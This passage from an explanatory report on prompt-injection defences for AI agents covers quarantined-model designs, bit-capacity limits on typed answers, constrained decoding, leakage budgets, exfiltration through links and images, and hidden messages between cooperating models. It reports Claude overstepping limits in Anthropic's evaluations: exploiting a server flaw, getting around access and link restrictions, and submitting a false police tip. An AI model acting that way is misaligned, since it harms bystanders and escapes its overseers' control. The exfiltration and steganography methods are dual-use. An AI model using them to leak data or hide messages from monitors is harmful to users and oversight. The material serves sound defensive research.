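The third agent keeps the tags but uses a typed answer. The agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on what the quarantined model answers. Neither number is private, so both pass the check. But an injection can instruct the model to answer 1 only if the notes contain a certain fact, and the attacker learns from the reply whether they do. The job-offer attack on the email assistant works the same way. Dongol notes that CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but does not model it.

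FIDES would also accept the third agent. Costa and colleagues' proven guarantee covers secrets that the agent copies into a message, but not secrets that influence which message it sends. They chose this weaker guarantee because covering both would stop an agent from sending almost anything publicly once it had read something private.

A designer can close this particular leak by limiting what the quarantined model reads. In Dongol's examples, the model's answer can depend on the notes only because the question includes them. If the agent needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, it can show the model only that email.

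#### Limits of the comparison

Relative security does not limit how much an attacker learns at once. Dongol gives the example of a service that lets outsiders guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong". Suppose the secret is a four-digit code and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, an honest guess could tell them apart. But an honest guesser might need 9,999 attempts to be sure of the code, while the injection reveals it in one. The agent fails a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which requires that the matching honest input not depend on the secret.

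As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the paper's best general defence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. Dongol proves that this makes any fixed plan relatively secure, provided that each injection triggers a single action and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. However, an agent that loses its email tool after reading an email can't reply to it. An agent that isn't allowed to do anything also passes the security test, so a designer has to check separately that their agent still does its job.

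The definition covers only leaks. Dongol excludes injections that make the agent delete a file or accept a false meeting without revealing anything.

The same comparison is still useful for steering. The email assistant asks the quarantined model a single question, whether any of three emails requests a meeting. Without an injection, an attacker can cause a false yes by sending a fake request, but can't cause a false no, because a genuine request from someone else would still count. With an injection in one email, the attacker can make the model answer no even if another email contains a genuine request. If the assistant asks about each email separately, the attacker controls only the answer about their own email, and the injection gives them almost nothing that a fake request wouldn't. This takes three answers instead of one, so the total number of bits goes up, but the attacker still controls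 only one.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attacks in AgentDojo and in Jacob and colleagues' tests were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep revising the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that did this over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked all three secrets that the researchers had planted. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each response before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for designs that put the check outside the model, but software can recognise a planted secret much more easily than a false meeting time.

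Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that researchers have not yet tested defences outside the model against attackers who adapt to them. They cite earlier work on twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. Attackers who adapted got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

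Narisetty and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on one outside defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the attack presented the harmful action to that model as routine and already approved. On average, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack, 27.1% compared with 45.2% without it.

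Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence that such defences hold up. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. In one of those settings, no attack worked even without a defence. The polite wording meant to fool the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The researchers did not try attacks that use only the tools the rules allow, and they did not test FIDES, CaMeL or typed answers.

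They also identify weaknesses that checks at the tool would not fix. Every system that labels data depends on someone labeling it correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Most systems also trust whatever the user types, so if a user pastes in an attacker's text, the system trusts that too.

They find the email assistant's meeting task the hardest. As they describe it, CaMeL handles this task by asking the user to approve the action. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would soon click "OK" on every such request without reading it. FIDES avoids the interruption with its one-bit exception, which lets an untrusted "yes" trigger some actions judged harmless enough in advance.

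With typed answers, a tester can skip the injection and give the planner the permitted answers directly. In the shopping agent, a single review can produce only 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of scores, so the tester can try every pair to see whether any changes what the agent buys. The bug-fixing agent has far too many possible handoffs to try them all, but a tester could still search for the most damaging ones, starting with those that point the coding agent at the login code.

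## How many bits does a typed answer really carry?

The capacity of a typed answer depends on how many values its format permits. This count is valid only if software stops the model from writing anything else, as constrained decoding does.

### How constrained decoding works

A designer describes the permitted answers in a *schema*, which lists the fields of an answer and the values each field may take. Most schemas describe data in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange named values. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company enforces a schema:

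1. Before the model starts writing, software converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid.
2. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it always does.
3. The software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next in a valid answer.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
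5. The model samples its next token from those that remain, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose the quarantined model has to choose how to handle an invitation, and the permitted answers are "accept", "decline" and "defer". The last two begin with the same token, "de". An injected email has made the model favor "Forward the password resets", so it gives "Forward" a probability of 85%, "accept" 10% and "de" 5%. The grammar rules out "Forward", so the software scales "accept" up to 67% and "de" to 33%. If the model then picks "de", it might give "cline" 30%, "fer" 10% and illegal tokens the other 60%. The software scales "cline" up to 75% and "fer" to 25%.

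| Answer | Probability without the constraint | Probability with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| accept | 10% | 66.7% |
| decline | 1.5% | 25% |
| defer | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Anything else | 88% | 0% |

The attacker has no way to produce a fourth answer.

The constraint also slightly distorts the model's answer probabilities. If the designer let the model write freely and discarded every invalid answer, "accept" would make up 83% of the remaining answers, rather than the 67% it gets under constrained decoding. Constrained decoding checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it picks "de" a third of the time, even though the model would usually have continued from there to an invalid answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes several methods that try to correct this.

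Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, avoided this by building an index in advance. For each stage a partly written answer can reach, the index lists the tokens that may follow, so the software only has to look them up.

OpenAI also trained its model to follow schemas, but training alone produced valid answers only 93% of the time on its benchmark. Adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The difference matters more for security than for ordinary use, because an attacker would deliberately try to cause invalid answers.

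An answer can fit the allowed format and still be wrong. Willard and Louf asked a small GPT-2 model what year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only years from 1900 to 1999. The output was 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Counting the bits in three agents

When an answer has several fields, the numbers of possible values multiply and the bits add up. The schemas that Jacob and colleagues wrote for their shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents vary enormously in size:

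| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among three repair plans | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One calendar slot (7 days × 9 hours) | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Scores for one review (two whole numbers from 0 to 10) | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| List of up to five calendar slots | about 1 billion | 29.9 bits |
| Bug-fixing handoff with ten code regions | about 10^106 | about 350 bits |

The limit of five slots is an assumption, and so are some of the numbers behind the last row. The schema offers 52 bug categories (5.7 bits) and three sizes of fix (1.6 bits). Each suspicious region of code then has a file, a role, a first line and a last line. The schema lists eight roles, which is 3 bits. If the project has 3,000 files of 1,000 lines each, the file takes 11.6 bits and the two line numbers take 10 bits each, which makes about 34.5 bits per region. With ten regions, the total is

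5.7 + 1.6 + 10 × 34.5 ≈ 352 bits, or 44 bytes.

Doubling the number of regions adds about 345 bits, while doubling the number of files in the project adds only 10.

At one byte per character, 44 bytes is exactly enough for the sentence "In login.py let user eve in with no password". But the coding agent would receive a list of files and line numbers, with no instruction to read them as a sentence.

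### No instructions, or few bits?

People often merge the argument that typed answers can't express an instruction with the argument that they carry few bits. Only the first applies to the bug-fixing handoff, which can carry many bits, as can a whole number with no upper limit.

The no-instruction argument is a claim about how the receiver reads the answer. The argument is enough if the receiver takes every number at face value, as a score or a line number, and the designer only needs to stop the attacker from giving the receiver a new task. It is also the only argument available for the bug-fixing handoff, because with 352 bits the 2^k bound gives no useful limit unless the chance of harm from a fixed message is below about 1 in 10^106, and no amount of testing could show that.

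The argument can fail if the receiver decodes the numbers. In ASCII, a standard code for text, 72 and 105 spell "Hi", and many language models can read such codes. An attacker could send a long list of numbers and hope that the planner decodes it into an injection, which is why Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. The same attack could work with one very long number, since 132 digits can encode 44 characters at three digits each. Their safe types include whole numbers of any size, so a designer who uses them should also limit the size of numbers, as Jacob and colleagues did for the review scores.

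Line numbers can also lead the receiver to an instruction written somewhere else. If an attacker had put a comment in one of the project's files, the handoff could send the coding agent straight to it. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by assuming the code itself is clean.

The few-bits argument holds however the receiver reads the answer. A designer needs it when the receiver might have a backdoor, might learn from the numbers it receives, or might pass a secret on to an outsider. Having few bits also makes it possible to test every answer. But few bits are not enough if one of the permitted answers is dangerous, so the designer still has to vet every option on a list.

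Both arguments apply to the review scores, because nothing about a 7 would lead the planner to treat it as a command and there are only 121 possible pairs of scores to test.

### Narrowing an answer further

The simplest way to remove bits is to use coarser values. Replacing each of the two 0-to-10 review scores with low, medium or high reduces their combined size from 6.9 bits to 3.2. In the bug-fixing handoff, the quarantined model could point to a block of 50 lines instead of an exact first and last line, and name at most three regions instead of ten. These changes would cut the handoff from 352 bits to about 64, but would probably make the repairs somewhat worse. At 64 bits, there are still far too many possible messages to test them all.

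Combining many sources can reduce the number of bits further. For a product with 21 reviews, the shopping agent's quarantined model produces about 145 bits of scores, but the two medians that reach the planner carry only 6.9 bits. With an even number of reviews, a median can fall halfway between two scores, which raises the figure to 8.8 bits.

An attacker who controls only one review has even less influence. In the earlier example of nine reviews, the attacker had 0 bits of influence because the median stayed at 8 whatever score that review received. If the two middle scores among the eight honest reviews were 6 and 9 instead, the attacker could set the median to 6, 7, 8 or 9, which is 2 bits.

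The order of the fields in an answer can also carry information. A program that reads JSON usually ignores this order, but it is part of the input to a language model. The four fields of a code region can appear in 24 orders, which adds 4.6 bits per region, or 46 bits for ten regions. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, states that fields always appear in the order the schema gives. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces the same rule for its models.

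Lists need separate treatment because the model chooses the order of their items. Sorting the ten code regions by file and line number removes up to 21.8 bits, but it also hides from the coding agent which region the quarantined model ranked most suspicious. For the calendar, the order of the proposed times hardly matters, so sorting them and removing duplicates loses little and cuts a list of up to five slots from 29.9 bits to 22.9.

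JSON also allows any number of spaces between values and several ways of writing the same number, such as 5, 5.0 and 5e0. Ordinary software can remove these differences by reading the values and writing a fresh copy for the planner.

### Where extra bits get in

A single free-text field can invalidate these bit counts. OpenAI's guide includes an example schema for a calendar event in which the name, the date and each entry in the list of participants are free text. An answer can match this schema and give the date as "Friday, and forward the password resets to Eve". Restricting the text to a pattern doesn't always help, since "forward-all-password-resets@example.com" is a valid email address.

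Decoders may also fail to enforce a schema's limits on numbers and lists. OpenAI enforces minimum and maximum values and maximum list lengths during decoding, except in fine-tuned models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that most of its software helpers remove numerical limits from the schema and put them in the field's description, where the model can read them. Some helpers then check the finished answer against the original schema. Databricks' *Structured outputs* says that its service doesn't enforce size limits on lists. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which tested six constrained decoding systems on 10,000 real schemas, also found gaps in what they support. A designer might therefore count a score from 0 to 10 as 3.5 bits when the decoder would accept a number of any length. A few lines of code that reject out-of-range values solve this problem on every platform.

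Some answers don't follow the schema. If an OpenAI model refuses a request, its explanation arrives as free text in a separate field, and if the model reaches its length limit, its answer stops partway through. The planner should see neither, so the software can replace both with a fixed "no answer" value. This adds a third possible message to a yes/no channel, which raises its capacity from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

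Only the designer or a planner that has read nothing untrusted should write the schema, because an untrusted party who writes it can put an instruction in a field name or an option.

### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Evidence from 2026 seems contradictory, partly because researchers have tested different things. A designer can ask for a format in the prompt, enforce it during decoding, or leave the model no room to reason before it answers, and these choices have very different effects.

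Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder. They gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when the decoder enforced the format as well, so most of the loss came from the request. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 percentage points lower in maths when the decoder enforced the XML format. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

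Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the grammar must permit the correct answer. Then

P(correct, with the constraint) = P(correct, without it) / Z,

where Z is the product, over the steps of the correct answer, of the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens. Z can't exceed 1. In the invitation example, if "decline" is correct, Z is 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, so its probability rises from 1.5% to 25%.

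Their experiments on open models agree with the proof. The largest accuracy gains, up to 17.4%, came from narrowing the range of answers. For instance, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, they allowed only four-letter answers. A narrower format can therefore improve accuracy as well as security.

Limiting the allowed answers works only if the correct one is still on the list. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input doesn't fit the schema, because it has to fill in the fields. Adding "unclear" as an option to a yes/no question prevents this and increases the most the answer can carry by 0.6 bits.

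In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for the required format, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Every entry had a valid format in both cases, so a developer who checked only the format would have missed the errors. Nearly all of them were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues rules out such a fall if its conditions hold, so the prompts probably differed or the decoder blocked some valid ways of writing the entry.

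The loss of accuracy from formatting is clearer on difficult problems. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), models solved competition maths problems either freely or in a long JSON format with separate fields for the analysis, the steps and the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Haiku's score fell largely because it ran out of tokens before it finished. This helps to explain why Lee and colleagues, who used simpler formats and a broader set of maths problems, found no loss for the same model. Even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133.

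The worst result came when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which left almost no reasoning before the answer. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Letting models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss from the JSON format and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues also found that a separate formatting step helped. It significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened them in only two. The extra step roughly doubles the number of tokens.

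The quarantined model can reason at length about an email and still send the planner only a yes or no, so the capacity is still 1 bit if the software discards the reasoning. But developers often let a model reason by adding a free-text reasoning field to the schema. If the planner receives that field along with the answer, an attacker can put an injection in it.

Most of these tests used maths problems and puzzles. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects when a model only has to extract a fact, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The bug-fixing agent has a harder job than that, but its quarantined model explores the code freely before it fills in the handoff, so the effort of formatting probably explains little of the agent's lower success rate.

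## What leaks through repeated use and through outputs nobody counted?

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, but an assistant answers many emails, and the bits add up. The people who write to it can also observe more than its answers. They may notice how quickly a reply arrives, or own a website that the assistant opens. A designer who limits only the size of each answer can therefore let out far more information than the limit suggests.

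### One bit at a time

Suppose the email assistant can read a 128-bit encryption key, and an attacker can learn one bit from each email they send it, as in the job-offer attack. After n emails, the attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is at most 2^(n − 128). This limit is about 1 in 270 million after 100 emails and 1 in 2 after 127, so the attacker needs at least 128 emails to be certain of the key.

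Limiting each message slows leakage, but the total still grows with use. An assistant that answers 100 emails a day could finish leaking the key on the second day. At just under 1 bit per second, a rate acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book guideline, the same key would leak in a little over two minutes.

Attackers can stop early if they can test guesses themselves, for example on an encrypted file they have copied. After 88 answers, about a trillion keys are still possible, and a computer that tries a billion keys per second can check them all in less than 20 minutes.

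A rate limit does protect a secret that expires. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits and might be valid for ten minutes. If the assistant gives one single-bit answer a minute, the attacker gets at most 10 bits in that time, which raises their chance of guessing the code from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

### When the answers are unreliable

Real answers are often noisy, because the model sometimes gets them wrong or ignores the attacker's instructions. An attacker can make up for this by asking again. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a law for how many queries this takes:

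number of queries ∝ log(1/ε) / I(Z ; T),

where ε is the chance of error that the attacker will accept, T is what the attacker wants to know, Z is what they observe from one query, and I(Z ; T) is the mutual information between the two. Doubling the bits leaked per query halves the number of queries. Accuracy is cheap by comparison, since reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number.

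Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, but it works only as a rule for how the cost grows. One noiseless answer settles a yes/no secret with no error at all, while the formula would require seven queries for an error of 1%. For a long secret with K possible values, they give a form that is a true minimum:

number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) × log2 K − 1) / I(Z ; T).

If each answer about the 128-bit key has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most about 0.53 bits. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of getting the key wrong then needs at least 237 queries. The noise nearly doubles the minimum number of queries but doesn't protect the key.

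They tested the law on attempts to extract *system prompts*, the hidden instructions that developers give a model. The attacks started from 20 handwritten requests and could use up to 2,000 queries. An attack succeeded if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 for similarity to the original. When the attacks adapted to the model's replies, the number of queries needed fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the measured information per query. Attacks that only paraphrased the original requests needed far more queries and did not follow the law. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning and token probabilities, as well as its answer, cut the number of queries roughly tenfold.

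These measurements support the law's shape, but a designer can't use them to determine how many queries are safe. They measure information about whether an attack succeeded, not how many bits of the prompt leaked. The estimates also err on the low side, so a safety limit based on them could be too loose.

### Who keeps the count

Kaneko and Baldwin call the bits leaked per query a *leakage budget*, but a designer also needs a cap on the total across queries. The cap could apply to a session, a user or the life of the system.

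A session budget is easy to enforce because the count restarts with each conversation. But if the budget is 20 bits, seven sessions are enough to reveal a 128-bit key. A budget for each user prevents this only if attackers can't open more accounts. Seven cooperating users could each ask about a different part of the key and combine their answers.

The count protects the key only if it includes every answer that could have depended on the key, no matter who received the answer. Replacing the key starts a new count, but a medical history can't be replaced, so its budget has to last as long as the system does.

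A lifetime budget can make a service useless. If 1,000 customers share a total of 40 bits, most of them will never get an answer, and one attacker can use up all 40 on the first day. Giving each customer a fixed share would stop the attacker from doing this, but most customers would still never get an answer. It is usually better to keep the key away from the model that answers the questions, because answers that can't depend on the key use up none of the budget.

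Ordinary software has to keep the count, since an attacker who controls the quarantined model could make it report a false one. The count must also include the output of every copy of the system. If two servers each allow 64 bits and don't share a counter, together they can reveal the whole key.

### Outputs outside the declared interface

Counting 1 bit for each yes or no can still underestimate how much leaks. Suppose an attacker can distinguish yes, no and three different error messages, and can tell in which of eight time intervals each one arrived. The assistant might also not answer at all. That makes 5 × 8 + 1 = 41 possible observations, or about 5.4 bits per email. The attacker might then need only 24 emails, instead of 128, to learn the 128-bit key.

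The length of an answer can also carry information, even if encryption hides the words. A reply of 1 to 1,000 characters can carry almost 10 bits through its length alone.

Encryption can also make an output look harmless when it isn't. Willison describes research from 2026 on the encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent to customers with their models' answers. All the models in a family used the same encryption key, so the researchers could pass a block from a strong model to a weaker one and get the weaker model to write out the contents. The attack stopped working after they reported it.

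#### What the agent's path reveals

The agent's choice of tools is another output. Microsoft's FIDES agent guarantees a property called *explicit secrecy*. To check this property, take two mailboxes that differ only in their private data and record the steps the agent takes with the first. The same steps, applied to the second mailbox, must produce the same publicly visible results. In symbols,

if d1 =L d2, then g(d1) =L g(d2),

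where d1 and d2 are the two mailboxes, =L means that an outsider sees no difference, and g is the combined effect of the recorded steps.

This definition rules out copying a private email into a public message, but it ignores that the agent may take different steps with the second mailbox. For example, an agent might search a pharmacy's website if the inbox contains a prescription and a bookshop's website if it doesn't. Neither search includes private data, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but the pharmacy can learn from its visitor records that the inbox contains a prescription.

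Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer limited information from it. The amount depends on the agent. If an agent makes four calls and can choose any of ten tools each time, there are 10,000 possible sequences, or about 13 bits. Costa and colleagues accept this leak to keep the agent useful, and note that web browsers and the Android privacy tool TaintDroid make the same compromise. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

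#### A reply that arrives one step early

In an example from Dongol, a sensible safeguard creates a timing leak. A user named Alice has an agent that reads an email, asks her to approve the exact text of a reply, and then sends it. Each approval allows one message. The agent's memory also holds private data that it should never send. An attacker's email tells the agent to send that data, and the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends it.

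Usually, the private data differs from the approved text, so the software that checks each call blocks the injected message, and the agent sends Alice's reply at the normal time. But if the private data is identical to the approved text, the software allows the injected message, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the planned reply as a duplicate.

The attacker receives one message with the same text whether or not the private data equals Alice's reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra, and Dongol proves that the agent is secure against such an attacker. But the message arrives one step earlier when the data and the reply match, so an attacker who can time the steps learns whether they match.

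This leak can reveal at most 1 bit, and the two texts will almost never match by chance. The leak would be more serious if the attacker could influence what Alice approves. If the private data were a four-digit code and the attacker could get her to approve four-digit replies, each reply would test one guess.

Approving use of the email tool, but not the exact text, would be much worse. The injected message could then contain the private data itself, and it would use up the approval, so Alice's own reply would never go out.

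### Reading a web page sends a message

Opening a web page sends information out, though designers often treat it only as a way to receive information. The request gives the website the page's address, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. If an attacker can make an assistant add private data to an address on the attacker's website, the assistant sends the attacker that data when it tries to open the page.

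Loading an image sends the same kind of request, as it did in the password-reset attack. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed this in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added a first check to ChatGPT that December but left it out of some places, including the Mac and iPhone apps.

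Similar leaks have continued in other products. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists EchoLeak (2025) and SearchLeak (2026), which both used images, and Reprompt (2026), which used web requests made by Microsoft's Copilot. The security company PromptArmor found that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack can also leak data. When an agent posts a link, the app may request the page to show a preview. That request sends out any data in the link without a click, through software that the agent's designer doesn't control.

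#### Spelling out data with permitted links

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI responded to an earlier attack by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as given. The security company Radware then got around this rule with an attack it named ZombieAgent. SecurityWeek reports that the attack used a malicious email containing a separate ready-made link for each letter and digit, and one for a space. The order in which ChatGPT opened the links spelled out the data, so it never had to change a link.

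Each visit to one of 37 links can carry about 5.2 bits. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates OpenAI's fix to December 2025.

A similar weakness appeared in Claude in July 2026. Anthropic's page-reading tool could open addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had found, but not addresses Claude had made up. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, describes using this to obtain his own name, employer and home town from Claude, whose memory feature adds a summary of the user's past conversations to every new one. His test website got Claude to spell out these details by following links letter by letter. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and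 it stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

OpenAI's January 2026 post describes a different rule. A separate program with no access to users' conversations records public web addresses. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if it is in that record. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data.

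But the choice among public addresses can still carry information. As Embrace The Red notes, an attacker whose website already has 36 pages in OpenAI's record can assign one to each letter and digit, and OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges this. The capacity of a visit depends on how many addresses the attacker can recognise:

| What the assistant may open | Capacity of one visit |
|---|---|
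| Any address with 100 freely chosen characters, from an alphabet of 64 | 600 bits |
| One of 4,096 public pages on the attacker's website | 12 bits |
| One of 37 ready-made links | 5.2 bits |
| The same page every time | 0 bits |

The table leaves out whether and when the visit happens, which can add more.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or saving each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. This makes it harder to spell out words with repeated letters, but with 36 pages, an attacker who sees the order of the visits can still receive up to about 140 bits, enough for the encryption key. If requests arrive out of order and the attacker can tell only which pages the agent opened, the maximum is 36 bits. A designer who wants a lower maximum also has to limit the number of visits.

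### Unintended actions on real websites

These leaks all involve an attacker, but a model may also get around a restriction simply to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-reading tool.

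A shortened link forwards the visitor to another address, so a check of only the first address can miss the real destination. Access intended for reading can also be used for writing, such as by submitting a form. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Such a message takes only a sentence or two, but could waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

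Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This closes the whole channel for those tests, but testers must then build copies of websites to see how a model behaves on the web, and the copies may differ from the real sites in ways that matter.

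### What it costs to close these channels

To remove a timing leak, the assistant can release every answer at a fixed time after the request. If most answers take two seconds but the slowest takes 30, everyone has to wait 30 seconds. Releasing answers after either five or 30 seconds would shorten most waits, but would leak up to 1 bit per answer. Random delays slow answers down less, but they only make the channel noisier, so a patient attacker can average them out by sending more requests. Padding every reply to the same length hides its original size, but requires sending more data.

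Returning the same error message for every failure prevents an attacker from learning which check failed. But an honest user also can't tell whether they mistyped an address or the mail server is down. The operator can keep the details in a private log, as long as no untrusted component can read it.

An agent's path leaks nothing if the agent calls the same tools in the same order whatever the data contains. This works for a data-independent task such as copying the three latest emails into a chat message. For the meeting task, the assistant would have to call the calendar tool every time and write a dummy entry when nobody had asked for a meeting, which wastes calls and clutters the calendar. A fixed sequence doesn't work for an agent that has to decide what to read next, such as one investigating a software bug.

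A list of allowed websites can suit an assistant with a narrow job, such as reading one company's manuals, but would be too restrictive for one that researches unfamiliar topics. Anthropic lets developers restrict its page-reading tool to chosen websites, which Willison considers much stronger protection than only blocking addresses that the model makes up. OpenAI notes that a trusted website may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and that frequent warnings can teach people to click through without thinking.

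OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard that detects when ChatGPT would send something it learned in the conversation to an outside website, then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Asking the user has limited value because people often approve things they shouldn't. In an Anthropic study described by Willison, 1,053 paid developers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused.

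Willison also passes on advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their outgoing network access, and keep passwords and other credentials out of their reach. Another program then has to perform any step that needs those credentials.

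## How much can cooperating models hide in ordinary text?

An agent that can send free text can leak a secret by hiding it in its choice of words, without using a web address or a timing trick. A monitor that reads every message may find nothing wrong. This matters most when the receiver cooperates, for instance when two copies of an untrusted model work for different departments and one holds data that the other isn't allowed to see.

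### Two prisoners and a warden

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters only if he can read everything in them. He also hopes to fool them with forged letters, so they insist on adding a code to each letter that proves who wrote it.

The prisoners can hide a message in that code. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that if a letter carries r bits of proof, they can use h of them for a hidden message. The text the warden reads stays the same, but the proof shrinks to r − h bits. With 20 bits of proof, a forged letter passes about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for a hidden message, a forgery passes about once in 4,096 attempts.

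*Steganography* means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. The ordinary content is the *cover text*, and the version with a hidden message is the *stegotext*. The warden has to decide which of the two he is reading. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, calls a scheme *perfectly secure* if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = 0,

where P_C and P_S are the probabilities of each possible cover text and stegotext, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so reading the letter tells the warden nothing about whether it hides a message.

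For imperfect schemes, Cachin shows that if the divergence is at most ε bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^−ε, or about 93% for ε = 0.1. But if the prisoners hide something in each of 100 independent letters, the total divergence can reach 10 bits, and a warden who studies all the letters together might miss the scheme only about once in a thousand times.

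The definition depends on what counts as an ordinary letter. A string of random bits can perfectly hide an encrypted message, but Cachin points out that no warden would deliver such a string.

### Hidden capacity is the freedom to choose words

Suppose an honest writer would use either of two words equally often. A prisoner can let the choice between them stand for a hidden 0 or 1, and the letter will look as it always does. If the honest writer would nearly always use the same word, the prisoner can rarely use the other one without standing out. *Entropy* measures this freedom. For a text with possible versions x, each with probability p(x), it is

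H = sum over all x of p(x) × log2(1/p(x)).

A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, but if one of the words is chosen 98.7% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.1 bits.

The entropy of the cover text is the most that a perfectly secure scheme can hide in it on average. The receiver has to recover the hidden message M from the stegotext S, so S must vary at least as much as M does. Perfect security requires S to have the same probabilities as the cover text C. Therefore

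H(M) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this limit, and *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives the same figure from Cachin's definition.

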